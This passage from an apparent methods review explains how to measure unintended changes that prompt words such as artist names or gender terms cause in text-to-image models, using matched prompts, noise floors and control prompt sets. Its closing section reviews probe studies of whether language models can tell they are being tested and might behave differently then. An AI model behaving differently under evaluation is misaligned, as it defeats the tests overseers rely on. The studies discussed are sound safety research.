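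Users may want some of these extras. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, studied 1.8 million prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion and found artists' names among the words that best distinguished prompts for men from prompts for women. They remark that a name brings in facial features, outfits and accessories as well as colours and brushstrokes. They were describing how people use the names and did not test this on pictures.

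Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, made the comparison on a larger scale. Their dataset has 1.95 million images covering 110 artists. For each picture made with an artist's name, they generated another with the same seed and the same prompt minus the name, then measured the similarity of the two with CLIP. Some prompts were short ("a picture of … in the style of …"), and others were long prompts from real users.

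| Model | Similarity with and without the name, short prompts | Same, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| SDXL | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The name mattered less in long prompts for all three models, perhaps because a long prompt already specifies many details and leaves fewer for the name to affect. A reader might conclude that a more detailed prompt would help keep "Rembrandt" from adding clothes to the cow.

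A longer prompt might reduce the other things that an artist's name brings into a picture, but it seems to weaken the style too. Su and colleagues also compared the pictures with the average of the artist's real works. For SDXL, this similarity fell from 0.57 with short prompts to 0.48 with long ones. CLIP similarity covers subject as well as style, so we can't tell from these numbers which of the two falls faster.

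### Styles and their usual subjects

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, tried to measure style separately from subject. They trained a network, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), to turn pictures into vectors that are similar when the pictures' captions share a style label. The training set had about 512,000 images and 3,840 labels for artists, movements and media. Averaging the vectors of an artist's real paintings gives a "prototype" for that artist.

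They then scored pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 against the prototypes of 96 artists in two ways:

- **General style similarity** uses prompts that name no subject, such as "A painting in the style of Gustav Klimt".
- **Content-constrained similarity** uses prompts that fix the subject, such as "A painting of a woman reading a book in the style of Gustav Klimt".

The comparison is useful because the general score leaves the subject open, so a picture can score high by repeating what the artist usually painted. In the constrained version, the subject is the same for every artist, so the style has to show in a picture of something the artist may never have painted.

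When the prompt named no subject, Warhol's name always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and Klimt's produced *The Kiss* even when the seed changed. An artist's usual subjects sometimes appeared even when the prompt named a different one. A prompt for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade, known for his cosy cottages, still produced cottages, streams or gardens.

For women, the two scores were closely related across artists, which Somepalli and colleagues take as evidence that their descriptor measures style more than subject. But many of these artists painted women very often, so dogs are a harder test. Among artists whom the model generally imitated well, the more alike an artist's own paintings were, the further the score fell on dogs. The correlation was 0.568, so the similarity of the paintings accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the drop. The score fell a lot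 for Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, and Fra Angelico, who painted religious scenes, but only a little for Picasso and Jean Arp, whose subjects were more varied.

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that styles carry over better to new subjects when the artist painted a wide range of subjects. If so, prompt-based probing will be least reliable for artists who specialized in one subject, because a model trained on examples of a style with only one subject has had little opportunity to learn the two separately.

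The descriptor could also produce part of this correlation. Blanchard's prototype is an average of Paris streets, so if it contains any information about streets, a dog will score lower than a street even when the brushwork matches his perfectly. In the paper's examples, CSD matches dogs to the right painter even when the subjects differ, whereas CLIP tends to match them to other dogs. However, CSD often confuses Monet with Sisley and Loiseau, who also painted landscapes.

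*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) tested the descriptor on 1,799 real works by 91 artists. For each artist, Frochte took the typical similarity between two of the artist's own works and subtracted their typical similarity to works by the closest other artist. The result was negative for 23 of the 91. Isaac Levitan's landscapes, for example, were typically more similar to Ivan Shishkin's than to each other. The uncertainty is large for individual artists (only 2 of the 23 were clearly below zero), but the overall count was stable under resampling. When Frochte scored each work against an artist's whole collection, correcting for crowded regions of the vector space cut the number of negative cases from 15 to 4. The raw score is reasonable for finding similar pictures, but it shouldn't be read as the amount of an artist's style in a picture.

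Somepalli and colleagues also tried prompts that named two artists, this time with SD-XL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL. Most of the pictures showed women, although no prompt asked for one. They attribute this to what the five artists in the test usually painted. That explanation fits with Kirchner's carrot, but they don't report how often the same model paints a woman when the prompt names no artist, so we can't tell how many of the women appeared because of the artists' names.

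### Newer image models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several years old. Su and colleagues tried two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and found that an artist's name often had little or no effect on the style, even in a simple prompt, so they left both out of their benchmark. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data. In an earlier case, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, but version 2.1, whose training data reportedly left out his work, could not.

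Frochte got a more varied result from FLUX.1-dev, using 22 neutral subjects and three seeds per artist. With 91 artists to choose from, CSD matched 56% of the pictures to the named artist for the Japanese printmaker Sharaku and 53% for Georges de La Tour, but only 2% for Van Gogh and 0% for Monet. The low figures probably exaggerate FLUX's failure to imitate these painters, because CSD also matched only 7 of 48 pictures to Monet after Frochte trained an add-on for FLUX on his paintings, although Frochte judged that those pictures visibly had Monet's palette and brushwork.

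A model that responds weakly to a style name can still add features that nobody requested. *Beyond Starry Night* (2026) covers four recent model families (FLUX, Qwen, LongCat and Hunyuan), with 1,000 neutral prompts each for Van Gogh and the Chinese painter Qi Baishi, and counts frequent unrequested features in all four. These include motifs that recur in the painter's work, a generic palette, and the look of one overrepresented period. The palette and period look are arguably style, but only a fraction of it. Van Gogh painted in several ways, and a prompt for a subway platform in his style doesn't specify which one.

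Closed commercial models seem to do the same. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 a picture and asked for "Van Gogh style". The results repeatedly had swirls and thick brushstrokes, and often resembled *The Starry Night*. This is a judgement from a few examples, in a paper that proposes a rival method. Lee and colleagues did measure diversity for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose Van Gogh pictures scored 0.18, against 0.34 for his real paintings. The gaps were smaller for Chagall (0.22 against 0.29) and Renoir (0.23 against 0.31).

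So the pattern persists in 2026, at least for very famous painters, but researchers have to check its strength for each model and each name. FLUX is the difficult case because a name may have lost most of its effect on brushwork while still bringing in the painter's favourite motifs. A comparison with and without the name would then mostly measure the motifs. A researcher using such a model would need to establish that the name produces the style at all before asking what else it adds.

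## Measuring off-target change with matched prompts

To measure how an artist's name changes generated pictures, a researcher needs matched prompts with and without the name, a list of attributes to count, and a standard for judging the differences. The standard is needed because almost any change of wording alters a picture somewhat.

### From two prompts to a number

Matched prompts differ only in the target concept. Changing one word is often enough, but some concepts require more changes. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man and his son playing frisbee in a park. Replacing "man" with "woman" also requires changing "his" to "her", since otherwise a masculine pronoun would refer to the woman.

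The researcher then generates pictures from both prompts with shared seeds, as in the test for Rembrandt's cow. An object detector, or a vision-language model that answers a fixed list of questions, records the attributes. For an attribute a, the change is

Δ_a = p_a(concept prompt) − p_a(base prompt)

where p_a is the share of pictures that have the attribute.

Sharing seeds usually makes this estimate more precise. Suppose that, over 200 seeds, 50 of the base pictures are set indoors and 90 are with a painter's name added (these numbers are invented). The change is 20 percentage points. If we treat the two groups as unrelated samples, its standard error is 4.7 points. But the pictures come in pairs, and if b pairs gain the attribute and c pairs lose it, the standard error over n pairs is

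√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

With 55 pairs moving indoors and 15 moving outdoors, this gives 3.9 points.

If a detector gives the wrong yes-or-no answer at random with probability e, the measured difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a 5% error rate removes a tenth of it. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* when they deliberately corrupted their detector's answers. Making 5% of the answers wrong changed their scores by 10%, and making 10% wrong changed them by 17.3%. Errors that depend on the prompt are worse, because they can create a difference where there is none. For example, a detector that misses hats in dark pictures will detect fewer hats whenever the painter's name darkens the scene.

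The researcher next measures the noise floor, which is the difference between two samples when nothing of interest has been varied. One way is to rerun the same prompt with new seeds, which shows how far the rates drift by chance. Another is to keep the seeds and reword the prompt without changing its meaning, for example by writing "photograph" instead of "photo". If several such rewordings move the share of indoor pictures by up to 6 percentage points in either direction, a 20-point change stands out from the noise but a 5-point change doesn't.

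For measures of how similar two pictures look, it matters a lot whether the floor comes from a new seed or from a reworded prompt with the same seed. Pictures from different seeds usually look quite different, so a new seed sets a very lenient standard. Adding a painter's name to the prompt could move every cow from a field into a barn and still change the pictures less than a new seed would. Rewording the prompt and keeping the seed gives a fairer comparison.

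### Gender triplets

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) applied most of this procedure on a large scale, with gender as the target concept. They used triplets of neutral, feminine and masculine prompts. For four of their five prompt sets, they took captions from existing image datasets, kept those whose only word for a human was "person" or "people", and replaced that word with "woman" or "man" (or the plural). For the fifth, they had ChatGPT write sentences about people in various professions, such as an ecologist studying a forest, then added "female" or "male" before the profession.

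The largest set, from the COCO dataset, had 51,219 triplets with one seed each. The two smallest had 418 and 811 triplets, so they used five seeds per triplet. All three pictures in a triplet started from the same noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 each generated about 234,000 pictures across all the sets.

Real captions are more varied than a template like "a photo of a ...", but swapping words in them automatically can introduce errors. One published example turns "a small group of people" into "a small men of people". The two prompts differ in gender, but also in grammar and perhaps in the number of people they suggest. Reading at least a random sample of the matched prompts can help catch such errors.

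Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the neutral picture was closer to the masculine or the feminine one, and at which stage of generation the difference arose. At each stage they represented the two versions as vectors u and v and computed the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. At the text stage, the vectors are the text encoder's output. At the denoising stage, they are the compressed images after the last denoising step. For the finished pictures, they used several image networks, including CLIP and DINO, plus a measure of structural similarity (SSIM) that compares the pictures directly. The table gives their averages for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on two of the caption sets.

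| Measure | GCC: neutral and feminine | GCC: neutral and masculine | Flickr30k: neutral and feminine | Flickr30k: neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| Denoising | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
| Image, SSIM | 0.543 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.559 |
| Image, DINO | 0.545 | 0.581 | 0.584 | 0.601 |
| Image, CLIP | 0.797 | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

On most measures, the neutral pictures are closer to the masculine ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as consistent across all datasets and models, but in their supplementary CLIP results, the neutral pictures were slightly closer to the feminine ones for all three models on both COCO and Flickr30k. CLIP scores depend more on what a picture is about than on where things are in it, so layout may partly explain why the neutral pictures are closer to the masculine ones on the other measures.

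They also conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder, but the evidence for this is weaker. For the profession prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the text similarities were nearly identical (0.85784 for feminine and 0.85783 for masculine), yet the generated images still leaned masculine on every measure. Either the image network adds some of the bias, or a single cosine similarity is too crude to detect the relevant difference between the texts.

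A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is hard to interpret without a noise floor. A fourth prompt with "human" or "individual" in place of "person" would have supplied one by showing how similar two pictures are when the wording changes but the gender doesn't. Wu and colleagues did check whether the choice of random seeds could explain the result. They generated pictures for one triplet, about a person looking at falling balloons, with 1,000 seeds. The neutral pictures were again closer to the masculine ones than to the feminine ones, with DINO similarities of 0.625 and 0.557.

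### Counting the objects

Similarity scores don't tell us what changed. To find out, Wu and colleagues ran an object detector on every picture and computed a bias score for each object. As each triplet has one masculine and one feminine prompt, the score reduces to

BS(o) = C(o, masculine) / [C(o, masculine) + C(o, feminine)]

where C is the number of times the detector found object o in that group of pictures. A score of 1 means that the object appeared only with masculine prompts, 0 that it appeared only with feminine ones, and 0.5 that it appeared equally often with both.

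With Flickr30k captions and Stable Diffusion 2.0, fedoras, bow ties and suspenders scored 1, while veils scored 0 and shawls 0.02. Clothes had the most extreme scores, but the rest of the scene also differed by gender. Skateboarders scored 0.89, children 0.31 and salads 0.22, which means salads were about three and a half times as common with feminine prompts as with masculine ones, although the two prompts in each pair described the same scene.

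The bias score ignores how common an object is, which is a serious limitation. Wu and colleagues left out objects with fewer than 20 detections, but 20 fedoras in the 16,507 masculine pictures and none in the feminine ones would still give a score of 1, even though the rate of fedoras would have changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The score is useful for finding objects that appear disproportionately in one set of pictures, but Δ_a is better for judging how much they matter.

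Wu and colleagues then divided the objects by whether the prompt named them. Objects that the prompt left out, such as a basket at a picnic, differed significantly by gender in all five datasets. Named objects differed significantly only in COCO, by far the largest dataset. This fits the earlier evidence that a model falls back on defaults when the prompt leaves something open, and it is why they advise users to name the objects they want. Because of the COCO result, naming an object probably reduces the off-target change without removing it, and the other four datasets may have been too small to show the remaining difference.

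The detector missed a lot but raised few false alarms. In a check of 100 pictures whose prompts contained 346 nouns, people and the detector both found 227 of the things named. People could not confirm 8 of the detections. The detector missed "woman" most often, 10 times in all. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if their detector works less well on pictures of one gender, the error will look like a difference in the objects.

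Whether the clothes are off-target depends on the question being asked, as with a painter's hats. Wu and colleagues only report the differences, and note that associating women with dresses may be harmless while associating them with kitchens might not be.

### Newer models

These Stable Diffusion versions are old, and the newer evidence comes from studies with other designs. The masculine default persisted for at least a while. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) covers 100 prompts on each of three models, including SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Of the 300 prompt-model combinations, 74.7% leaned towards pictures of men and 31.7% produced only men.

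A default like this may account for much of the triplet result. If "person" produces a man three times out of four, the average of the neutral pictures will be closer to the masculine pictures than to the feminine ones, even if neutral wording has no other effect. Testing for another effect would require comparing the neutral pictures that show women with the pictures from the feminine prompts.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether surroundings affect the gender of the people depicted. They gave five models 3,217 prompts that named an activity, object or setting without naming a gender, generated 200 pictures for each, and recorded who appeared. Women were more common in scenes of care, and men in technical work and physical labour. So the association between gender and surroundings shows up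 in both directions, but we can't use the share of kitchen pictures that include a woman to infer how often the prompt "woman" produces a kitchen.

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results for current open models. It kept a person's occupation fixed and varied the setting and activity, using 92 occupations and 66,240 pictures from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Prompts gave no context, a context that suited the job, or an unrelated one. Many features associated with a job did not fade in unrelated settings, although we might expect them to if models treated occupation and setting separately. Dancers were female in at least 98% of the pictures from every model, and carpenters were male in at least 97%. The share of pharmacists in coats ranged from 31% to 50% across models but differed by less than 5 points between contexts within any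 one model.

Kolli and colleagues also checked the effect of wording by comparing versions of a prompt, and found no significant difference for 93.3% of the pairs of an occupation and an attribute. This is weak evidence of a low noise floor, because most of the attributes were rare. The average one appeared in about 1% of pictures, and each prompt had only 10 pictures per model, so most attributes would usually have been absent under any wording. Camera attributes, such as framing, were common enough for the test to have a chance of detecting a difference, and for them the figure fell to 64.9%. Some of the versions also changed the location or activity, so harmless rewording doesn't explain all of those differences. Still, a study of composition clearly needs to measure its own noise floor rather than reuse one measured on other attributes, such as hats.

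Shukla and colleagues come closest to measuring off-target change between prompts in newer models. They started with prompts for 26 occupations, wrote versions of each that specified one attribute (such as "old" or "female"), and measured seven others. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, specifying informal clothes made librarians look happier, and specifying that an athlete was South Asian mostly produced men.

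Their score, however, pools the pictures from all versions of the prompt and measures whether another attribute has become more or less evenly distributed. Suppose that half of the neutral pictures show formal clothes, all the male pictures do, and none of the female ones do. The pooled pictures are still half formal, so the score is zero, even though the clothes depend entirely on gender. Pooling suits their purpose, which is to predict whether making one attribute more diverse will make another less diverse, but a study of confounding needs the rates for each prompt separately.

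They also tested how many pictures this measurement requires. Using 40 pictures per prompt instead of 48 changed the scores by 10.5%, and using 16 changed them by 31.3%. Many published comparisons of art styles show fewer than 16 pictures per prompt, which is enough to illustrate a change but too few to estimate its size.

### Switching the prompt partway

Each matched prompt is normally used for a whole run, from the first denoising step to the last. Sammani and colleagues use both prompts in one run, a method they call prompt-conditioned intervention. They start with the base prompt and switch to the concept prompt at a chosen step, for example by adding "old" to a prompt for a person. They then check whether the concept appears in the finished picture.

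Repeating this for each possible switching step, with 100 seeds, gives a curve of insertion success. Time τ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and the curve's summary is the latest point at which the switch still succeeds half the time. For accessories this was τ = 0.41 in SDXL and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A switch after the midpoint can therefore still add an accessory in SDXL, but style has to be introduced earlier.

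This difference in timing could help separate a painter's style from the clothes that come with it, although Sammani and colleagues did not use their method for that. A researcher could switch to the painter's prompt at various steps and ask about both brushwork and hats each time. If a late switch added hats but left the brushwork alone, the two effects of the name would be separable in time. In that case, someone who switched late to protect the composition might get the hats and very little of the style.

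Later switches preserved more of the original picture. Switching at the point where insertion succeeded 90% of the time gave an average CLIP similarity of 0.77 between the edited and original pictures. Switching later, when insertion succeeded only 30% of the time, gave 0.93. Part of that increase came from the target appearing less often, so we can't determine from similarity alone how much off-target change the later switch avoided.

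The method has a noise floor because rewording the base prompt changes the results. Sammani and colleagues repeated the measurement in Stable Diffusion 2.1 for three types of concept, using five wordings of the base prompt. The success rates shifted slightly, but the curves kept their shape. Context had more effect than wording. For example, scrubs had to be introduced earlier when the person was in a street than in a hospital, so a result from one base prompt may not carry over to another.

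### When the base picture already contains the concept

A base prompt may not be neutral even when it doesn't mention the target. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often generates mountains for the prompt "a realistic photo of a landscape", and a prompt for a plain face may produce glasses. The contrast with the concept prompt then shrinks or disappears.

The effect on the insertion curve is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of base pictures that already contain the concept, and s the success rate of the switch in the others. If the concept never disappears once it is there, the observed success rate is

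b + (1 − b)·s

Suppose that 70% of the landscapes already have mountains. Switching the prompt at the last step does nothing, so s = 0, but the observed success rate is still 70%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that a mountain can enter the picture at any time. Comparing rates would instead make a strong effect look modest, because adding "with mountains" can raise the share by at most 30 points.

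Sammani and colleagues fix this in two stages. They first apply the seed filtering mentioned earlier, which discards any seed whose base picture already contains the concept. If too few seeds are left, they add negative guidance, which steers each denoising step away from the prediction for the unwanted concept. Writing "no mountains" in the prompt instead works badly. Negative guidance wasn't reliable by itself, and combining it with seed filtering gave the most stable results.

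Both repairs have drawbacks that matter more for measuring off-target change than for timing a concept. Filtering changes which pictures the result applies to. Landscapes without mountains may be mostly beaches and flat fields, where the word "mountain" could have different side effects. Negative guidance may also remove things that usually accompany mountains, such as snow. If the snow later returned, it would look like an off-target change caused by the concept prompt.

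Filtering also affects the noise floor. After the researcher discards every seed that produced a hat, the base prompt has a hat rate of zero. A harmless rewording will bring a few hats back, because some of the remaining seeds were close to producing one. If the rewording gives 4% and the painter's name gives 6%, the name has very little effect, even though 6% looks large next to the base prompt's zero. The researcher therefore has to run the rewording on the same filtered seeds.

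### Attributes that nobody thought to measure

A detector with a fixed list of questions finds only the changes those questions cover. If the questions are about hats and beards, it will miss that adding a painter's name to the prompt also makes the streets in the images wet.

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, ICCV 2025) introduces CompCon, a system that proposes the attributes itself. It usually compares two models on the same prompts. It places one model's pictures in the top row of a grid and the other's in the bottom row, and a vision-language model lists what appears more often in the top row. CLIP then scores each proposed attribute by how often it fits the top pictures clearly better than the bottom ones. Finally, a language model describes the kind of prompt that triggers the difference, writes new prompts to test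 the description, and revises it. CompCon found, for example, that PixArt put wet streets into bleak city scenes where SDXL-Lightning didn't.

The first part of CompCon could be used for off-target change by filling the two rows with pictures from a single model given two matched prompts. Dunlap and colleagues in effect tested this, because they needed examples with known answers. For each of 60 attributes, such as neon colours, they had a language model write pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned the attribute. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generated the pictures for both prompts. As noise, they added pairs of pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds.

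GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 1, how well each system's answers matched the true attribute. CompCon's top answer scored 0.60 on average, and the best of its top five scored 0.68. An earlier system, VisDiff, scored 0.47 and 0.62. A language model given only captions, which leave out many of the relevant details, scored 0.08 and 0.24. Even CompCon missed a fair number of differences that the prompts stated outright and that appeared in most of the pictures. It would presumably miss more of the differences the prompts didn't request, which may affect only one picture in five.

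A search can also start from an attribute and look for prompts that shift it. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes searches for gender in which "pink", "child" and the activity of reading shifted images towards women. Such a search adds several words at once, so a researcher still has to remove them one at a time to see which matter.

Single-concept edits are a more orderly way to vary a prompt. Kalibhat and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts a prompt states and some it leaves open, such as the time of day or the son's age in the frisbee scene. The model then adds, removes or replaces one concept at a time. They applied this method to Imagen 4, DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1, starting from 150 COCO captions. For pictures, they recorded only whether the edit made the result match its prompt less well, so the study doesn't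 report what else changed. But the list of unstated concepts is a good source of questions for a detector, and the edits could serve as matched prompts.

Their scoring also shows why such edits need a noise floor. They generated three pictures per prompt and kept the lowest score. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of failing to match, the prompt will fail about 49% of the time even without an edit. Scoring a harmless edit the same way would show how many of the failures come from the scoring.

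Automated discovery also risks false positives, because a system that proposes 100 attributes and tests each at the 5% level should find about five differences by chance. The usual remedy is to find candidate attributes with one set of seeds, then measure Δ_a for those candidates on new seeds.

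## Building a control prompt set

Comparing pictures generated from prompts with and without Rembrandt's name shows the name's total effect on how often hats appear. But the name brings in several concepts at once, including oil paint, the seventeenth century, Holland and portraiture. A control prompt set has prompts that include some of these concepts and omit others, so that a researcher can work out what causes the hats.

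### Kinds of control prompt

Suppose the prompt under study is "a painting of a woman by Rembrandt". Each control in the table can rule out a different explanation for a hat.

| Control | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | a woman | The model would have drawn the hat anyway |
| Minimal pair | a painting of a woman by an artist | The rest of the sentence brings the hat |
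| Related concept with the same confounder | a painting of a woman by Frans Hals | Any Dutch portrait painter of the period would bring the hat |
| Target word outside its meaning | a woman on Rembrandt Street | The word brings the hat even when it doesn't refer to a style |
| Crossed design | with and without Rembrandt, each in modern and in 17th-century dress | The hat comes from a period that always accompanies the name |

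A neutral baseline is easy to write, but it differs from the concept prompt in so many ways that comparing the two is not very informative. It may also not be neutral, as with the landscapes that already had mountains. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in text-to-image models, deals with this by adding an opposite prompt. It scores pictures from neutral, stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts, with averages N, S and A, and reports both S − N and S − A. In an invented example where N is 0.70, S is 0.75 and A is 0.20, S − N is only 0.05 because the neutral pictures are already close to the stereotype. That difference alone would make the stereotyped wording seem hardly to matter, but S − A is 0.55. For hats, the opposite prompt would describe a bareheaded woman.

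A minimal pair is a pair of matched prompts with the smallest possible edit. Writing "by an artist" instead of deleting "by Rembrandt" keeps the grammar and length the same. The comparison then rules out the rest of the sentence, but everything that comes with the name is still mixed together. (Even a one-word edit can change more than the researcher intended.)

Frans Hals shares Rembrandt's century, country and main genre. If his name produces just as many hats, the hats are not specific to Rembrandt. A lower number might reflect Hals's habits rather than Rembrandt's, so it is safer to use several painters. The comparison also removes any brushwork the painters share, which is a drawback if the target is Rembrandt's whole style. *EmergencyBias* (2026) applies a similar control to scenes, using 4,200 pictures of emergencies from seven models and 1,050 matched pictures without an emergency.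 The matched pictures are needed to tell whether a pattern in who appears in emergencies is just as common in calm scenes.

If the street name in "a woman on Rembrandt Street" also produces hats, the word "Rembrandt" can produce them without a request for his style. However, an image model may also use the painter's colours for the street, in which case this control contains some of the target. Subtracting it would then remove part of the style along with the unwanted effect of the word.

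### A ladder of prompts

An easy way to start is with a series of prompts, each of which adds one more detail suspected of making hats appear in the pictures. The numbers below are invented and assume 200 pictures per prompt.

| Prompt | Pictures with a hat | Increase | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | 6% | | |
| a painting of a woman | 12% | 6 points | medium |
| a 17th-century painting of a woman | 45% | 33 points | period |
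| a painting of a woman by Rembrandt | 63% | 18 points | artist |

Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would credit Rembrandt with 57 points. The ladder leaves him with 18.

Sampling error affects each of these steps. If we treat the groups as independent samples, the standard error is 2.8 points for the medium and 4.9 for the artist, so the effect of the medium is only just distinguishable from chance. Neighbouring steps also share a prompt, so an error in one prompt's result affects both steps. If the 45% is 4 points too high by chance, we overestimate the effect of the period by 4 points and underestimate the effect of the artist by the same amount.

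The artist's 18 points also depend on an assumption. The last prompt doesn't contain "17th-century", so the ladder relies on Rembrandt's name to bring in the period exactly as strongly as those words do. Suppose instead that 95% of the Rembrandt pictures show seventeenth-century dress, but only 70% of the pictures from the period prompt do. Suppose also that hats appear in 60% of pictures with such dress and 10% of pictures without it, whoever the painter is. The expected shares of hats are then

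- period prompt: 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 10 = 45
- Rembrandt prompt: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 10 = 57.5

In this case, 12.5 of the 18 points attributed to the artist come from the period. A researcher can check for this by recording dress as well as hats.

The ladder can also underestimate the artist's effect. Rembrandt is so famous that "a 17th-century painting" may already produce imitations of him, much as Chefer and colleagues found "Monet" in a model's representation of "painter". Suppose 45% of the period pictures have hats, but a third of those pictures imitate Rembrandt and have hats 63% of the time. The other two thirds must then have hats 36% of the time, so the gap between Rembrandt and other painters of the period is 27 points rather than 18.

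The order of the rungs also matters. Suppose that "a 17th-century painting of a woman by Rembrandt" gives 64%. Adding the period before the artist assigns 33 points to the period and 19 to the artist, while adding the artist first assigns 1 to the period and 51 to the artist. About 32 points can go to either, because either wording is enough to produce those hats. How to assign them depends on whether the researcher counts the dress of Rembrandt's time as part of his style, which generating more pictures can't settle.

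The artist's step includes the effect of anything the controls don't mention, which here includes Holland, portraiture and wealthy sitters. Adding a rung such as "a 17th-century Dutch portrait of a woman" would probably reduce the 18 points attributed to the artist. Any points left would be those that no control has accounted for so far, which doesn't show that Rembrandt's style causes them.

### Crossing the target with the confounder

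A crossed design doesn't depend on an order, because it combines every value of the target with every value of the suspected confounder. For Rembrandt and period, that takes four prompts (with invented results):

| | Present-day woman | 17th-century woman |
|---|---|---|
| A painting | 5% | 45% |
| A painting by Rembrandt | 17% | 65% |

The name adds 12 points for a present-day woman and 20 for a seventeenth-century one, or 16 on average. The 8-point difference between the two effects is called an interaction, and neither the ladder nor a single minimal pair could have revealed it. With 200 pictures per prompt, the standard error is 2.9 points for the average effect but 5.8 for the interaction. The design therefore measures the average effect of the name quite well, but establishing that the effect depends on the period would take many more pictures.

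Each two-valued confounder doubles the number of prompts, so a two-valued target and five such confounders require 2⁶ = 64. Some combinations make no sense (there are no seventeenth-century photographs), and models often replace unusual combinations with common ones. For example, prompts for present-day women by Rembrandt may produce women in ruffs. The researcher therefore has to check that the pictures match their prompts.

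Crossing is useful, for example, when researchers study whether a language model can tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell might behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers look for this ability by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. The training data are usually benchmark questions for tests and chat messages for ordinary use, so the probe could separate the two just by detecting multiple-choice options.

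Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the purpose of a prompt (test or real use) with its format (benchmark or casual), which gave four cells. Three used existing text: benchmark questions, opening lines from MuTual (a dialogue test) as casual tests, and real user requests from ShareGPT as casual requests. For the fourth, a language model rewrote ordinary requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained one probe on only the benchmark questions and casual requests, as in earlier work, and another on all four cells.

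| Purpose and format | Source | Labelled a test by the probe trained on two cells | Labelled a test by the probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark | rewritten ShareGPT | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe got both of the new cells almost completely wrong, as we would expect if it had learned only format. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so layout seems to matter more than tone. When format no longer predicted the label in the training data, the error on the rewritten requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%.

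Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the casual requests only 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length. Devbunova therefore divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 bins and drew as many casual requests as benchmark questions for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each type. The language model that rewrote the prompts sometimes filled in an answer, and this hid part of the confounding that the control prompts were meant to expose. The probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these answers were present, but 94–95% after they were removed.

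The 94.5% is good evidence against the usual probe, although the number of these cases that are errors is debatable, because a request rewritten as a question with four options does look like a test, whatever its origin.

The improvement to 7.2% is harder to interpret. The second probe was trained on prompts from all four cells and tested on new prompts from the same cells, whereas the first was trained on only two. Format no longer predicted the label, but the source of the text still did, so the second probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogue and ShareGPT topics without representing "test". Length could also have helped, because only the two original cells were matched for length and the MuTual lines were shorter. When Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, they labelled every one as ordinary use, so the second probe hadn't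 learned to recognise test prompts in general.

The study also used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only linear probes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same four-cell dataset in 32 model runs, but tested the models' own classifications of the prompts instead of probes. Its measure was AUROC, the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random non-test prompt (0.5 is chance). The best model reached 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the four-cell dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The confounding with format is therefore not limited to one model or to probes.

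Controlling the training data alone is not enough either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 minimal pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same format, but one states that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But the test prompts used for scoring came from a benchmark and the ordinary ones from real chats, so differences in source and wording could have contributed to the result.

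### Control tasks for probes

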